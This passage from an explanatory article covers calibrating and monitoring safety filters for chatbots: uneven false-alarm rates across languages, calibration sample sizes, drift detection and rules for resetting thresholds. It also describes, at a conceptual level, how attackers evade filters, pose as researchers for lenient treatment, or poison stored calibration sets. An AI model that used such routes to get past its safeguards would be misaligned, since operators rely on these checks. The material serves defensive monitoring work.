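The toxicity classifier used the same threshold for every language, but its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out its errors, but its ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones was close to chance in both languages. Qwen3Guard misses most of the hate written in Hindi, although it seems to treat Hindi speakers best if we count only false alarms. PolyGuard has higher rates of both false alarms and missed hate in Arabic than in English, so changing its threshold for Arabic would reduce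 one kind of error only by increasing the other.

These rates come from deliberately hard cases and would be much lower on ordinary traffic. The three guard models (Qwen3Guard in two sizes and PolyGuard) were built to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech. Sabadin founded Tuteliq, the company whose product Tuzhykov audited, and the other two authors work with the company. But the study tested no Tuteliq product.

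*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that non-Latin script alone raised the harm score from its multilingual filter, which was one cause of uneven false alarms. A fix helped only partly, and wrongly flagging harmless text remained the main multilingual error. Differences between topics can be modest. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports average error rates of 5.3% for education and 6.5% for politics and government in its English-only test.

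An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, but each would need its own calibration set. To be 95% confident that none of twelve languages exceeds a 1% ceiling, the operator would need about 546 harmless examples per language instead of 299, or 6,552 in total. If the usual error rate is 10%, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting a language with a rate 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Small tests can also show differences that are due to chance. With ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about 9 points on average.

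Equal false-alarm rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. If harmless requests in one language tend to score high, a higher threshold for that language reduces wrongful refusals but lets through more of the harm aimed at its speakers. Capping the false-alarm rate separately for each group can also lower total detection, because the operator can no longer accept more false alarms in the groups where doing so would catch the most harmful requests. And if the service is more lenient towards researchers, attackers can claim to be researchers, so the service has to vet anyone who makes that claim.

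### Keeping a threshold current

The flag rate is the easiest thing to track. At its 0.1% threshold, A flags about 1,055 requests a day, and chance typically moves that by about 30 if requests are independent. A rise in the false-alarm rate to 0.26% would add about 1,600 flags and be obvious within a day. But if attackers halved A's detection rate, daily flags would fall by only about 28, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation within a day.

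Scores contain more information than flags because every request has a score. Shire and Kim tested a check that uses the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts to estimate the false-alarm rate after an update. Across the layers of the models in their first phase, the check caught 92% of the cases where an update had at least doubled or halved the rate, and raised an alarm in 10% of the others. A rule based on the full area caught 2%. A general test for any change in the scores caught more than the check, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the other cases.

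A change in the flag rate still needs an explanation. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filtering system for AI agents, uses block rates and disagreements between old and new rules to indicate what someone should examine. Measuring the errors requires labelled examples. If A's daily flags doubled and all the extra flags were harmless, a random sample of 200 flagged requests would contain about 5 harmful ones. If all the extra flags came from an attack, the sample would contain about 105. One person spending two minutes on each request could read the sample in a day.

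Misses are much harder to find. At the 0.1% threshold, A lets through 45 harmful requests a day among nearly a million harmless ones. About one in 570 requests scoring between A's 0.1% and 0.5% thresholds is harmful, so labelling requests just below the threshold is more efficient than labelling at random. But that band contains only 7 of the 45 misses. To find the other 38, which score lower, the team needs other sources, such as user reports, hired attackers or a stronger filter run on a random sample.

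Appeals can reveal which topics or languages the filter handles badly, but they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because many people who are wrongly refused will leave without appealing and some who are rightly refused will appeal.

Before putting a new threshold into effect, a team can run it without acting on its flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month with their final system. This measures the live flag rate, which is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. It can't show how attackers will respond, because the new threshold isn't yet refusing their requests.

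It also helps to agree on rules for resetting before anything goes wrong. For A, they might be:

1. Before releasing a new version of the chatbot or the filter, score the stored harmless requests again and recompute the threshold.
2. If the flag rate leaves its normal range for two days, label 200 flagged requests before changing anything.
3. Every three months, collect a new set of harmless requests from live traffic and certify the threshold again.
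4. If no threshold meets both the false-alarm ceiling and the detection floor, retrain or replace the filter.

The second rule matters because a system that automatically raised the threshold whenever flags increased would let more harmful content through during an attack. The third is needed because testing with old prompts can reveal a change in the model but not a change in what users ask.

The stored set also needs protection from tampering, because a 1% threshold depends on about ten of every 1,000 examples. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of such a set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the recomputed threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

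### Comparing filters that will both face change

To include robustness in a comparison, an operator fixes both filters' thresholds first, then tests them on later traffic, other languages and an updated chatbot. An operator who expects some drift can also leave a margin below the 1% ceiling on false alarms. If either filter's false-alarm rate might triple between checks, both have to start at 0.33%. A's detection rate would then fall from 66% to 59% and B's from 52% to 32%, so A would catch 27 more harmful requests a day than B, up from 14.

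Suppose instead that only A drifts, perhaps because it is a probe and B is a separate text filter. If A's threshold leaves room for its false-alarm rate to triple, A still catches 59 harmful requests a day, compared with B's 52. B would become the better choice only if A's false-alarm rate rose more than tenfold between checks. However, A would also need a new threshold, and perhaps retraining, after each chatbot update.

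A's lead is much more sensitive to a loss of detection than to a rise in false alarms. If attackers learned to get past A with about a fifth of the requests it now catches, and made no progress against B, the two filters would be level at 52 a day. The operator would notice a tenfold rise in false alarms in live traffic almost immediately, but could miss that loss of detection for months. The operator should therefore spend most of the remaining test budget on new attacks against both filters.
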